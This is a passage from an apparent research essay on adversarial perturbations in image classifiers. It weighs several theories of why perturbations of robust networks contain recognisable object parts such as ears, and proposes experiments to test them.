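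A budget of 0.1, spread evenly over a 224×224-pixel image, changes each value by less than a tenth of a level. In the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, the perturbations that influenced people most came from networks trained with a budget of 3. So the best training budget for fooling other standard networks is much smaller than the best one for influencing people, although the comparison is rough because the studies used perturbations of different sizes. If perturbations transferred between networks mainly because they contained complete noses and ears, we would expect the two budgets to be about the same. The patterns that networks share are probably still too small or incomplete for people to recognise, which is compatible with entanglement but doesn't confirm it.

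A more specific prediction is that the small patterns depend on the parts they belong to. If researchers painted over the nose in every photograph of a dog and trained a standard network on the edited photographs, perturbations towards "dog" should lose any patterns that came from noses but keep dataset artefacts unrelated to noses. This experiment could be done with existing methods, and the transfer results are not a substitute for it.

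### Do the theories predict an ear?

All four theories can explain why robust networks have smoother or more natural-looking perturbations, but this doesn't explain why some perturbations contain object parts such as ears. A strong feature may be any large, reliable pattern, not necessarily a body part. Superposition concerns how many features a layer stores and how much they overlap, and would work the same way if none of them were body parts. The entanglement theory does refer to parts, but mainly to explain why perturbations of standard networks look like noise. It attributes the whole noses in robust networks' perturbations to robust features, but doesn't explain why those features should be noses.

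The theory of Srinivas and colleagues explains the most, because it distinguishes signal from distractor. Changes to a dog's lighting, pose, fur length or ear shape in a natural image all stay on the manifold, but only those that help to separate the classes are signal. An ear should therefore appear in a perturbation when ears distinguish the old class from the new one, and not otherwise. This would explain why Santurkar and colleagues saw stripes, and no new legs, when a horse became a zebra.

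Even if ears help a classifier tell cats from dogs, the theory doesn't predict that a perturbation will show a complete ear. Cats mostly have pointed ears and many dogs have hanging ones, but a classifier could separate them by the angle of a single edge. The best perturbation would then change that angle and leave the rest of the ear alone. If pointed ears, short muzzles and vertical pupils usually occur together, a classifier could also learn one feature for the whole face instead of one for each part, and a perturbation would change the parts together. The contours that Menn and colleagues found and the dog and cat heads in the universal perturbations of Park and colleagues look more like these combined changes than like separate ears.

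Researchers could test whether ears depend on the task by adversarially training three networks on the same photographs of cats and dogs, but with different labels. The first network would separate cats from dogs, the second would separate both from vehicles, and the third would separate indoor from outdoor scenes. Researchers would then perturb photographs of fish towards "dog", "animal" and "indoor" respectively. If the theory is right, viewers should find dog-like ears mainly with the first network, fur or general animal shapes with the second, and few animal features with the third, provided that the animals are equally common indoors and outdoors. If ears appeared just as often with all three, the choice of classes could not explain them, and we would have to examine which features of natural images adversarial training preserves in general.
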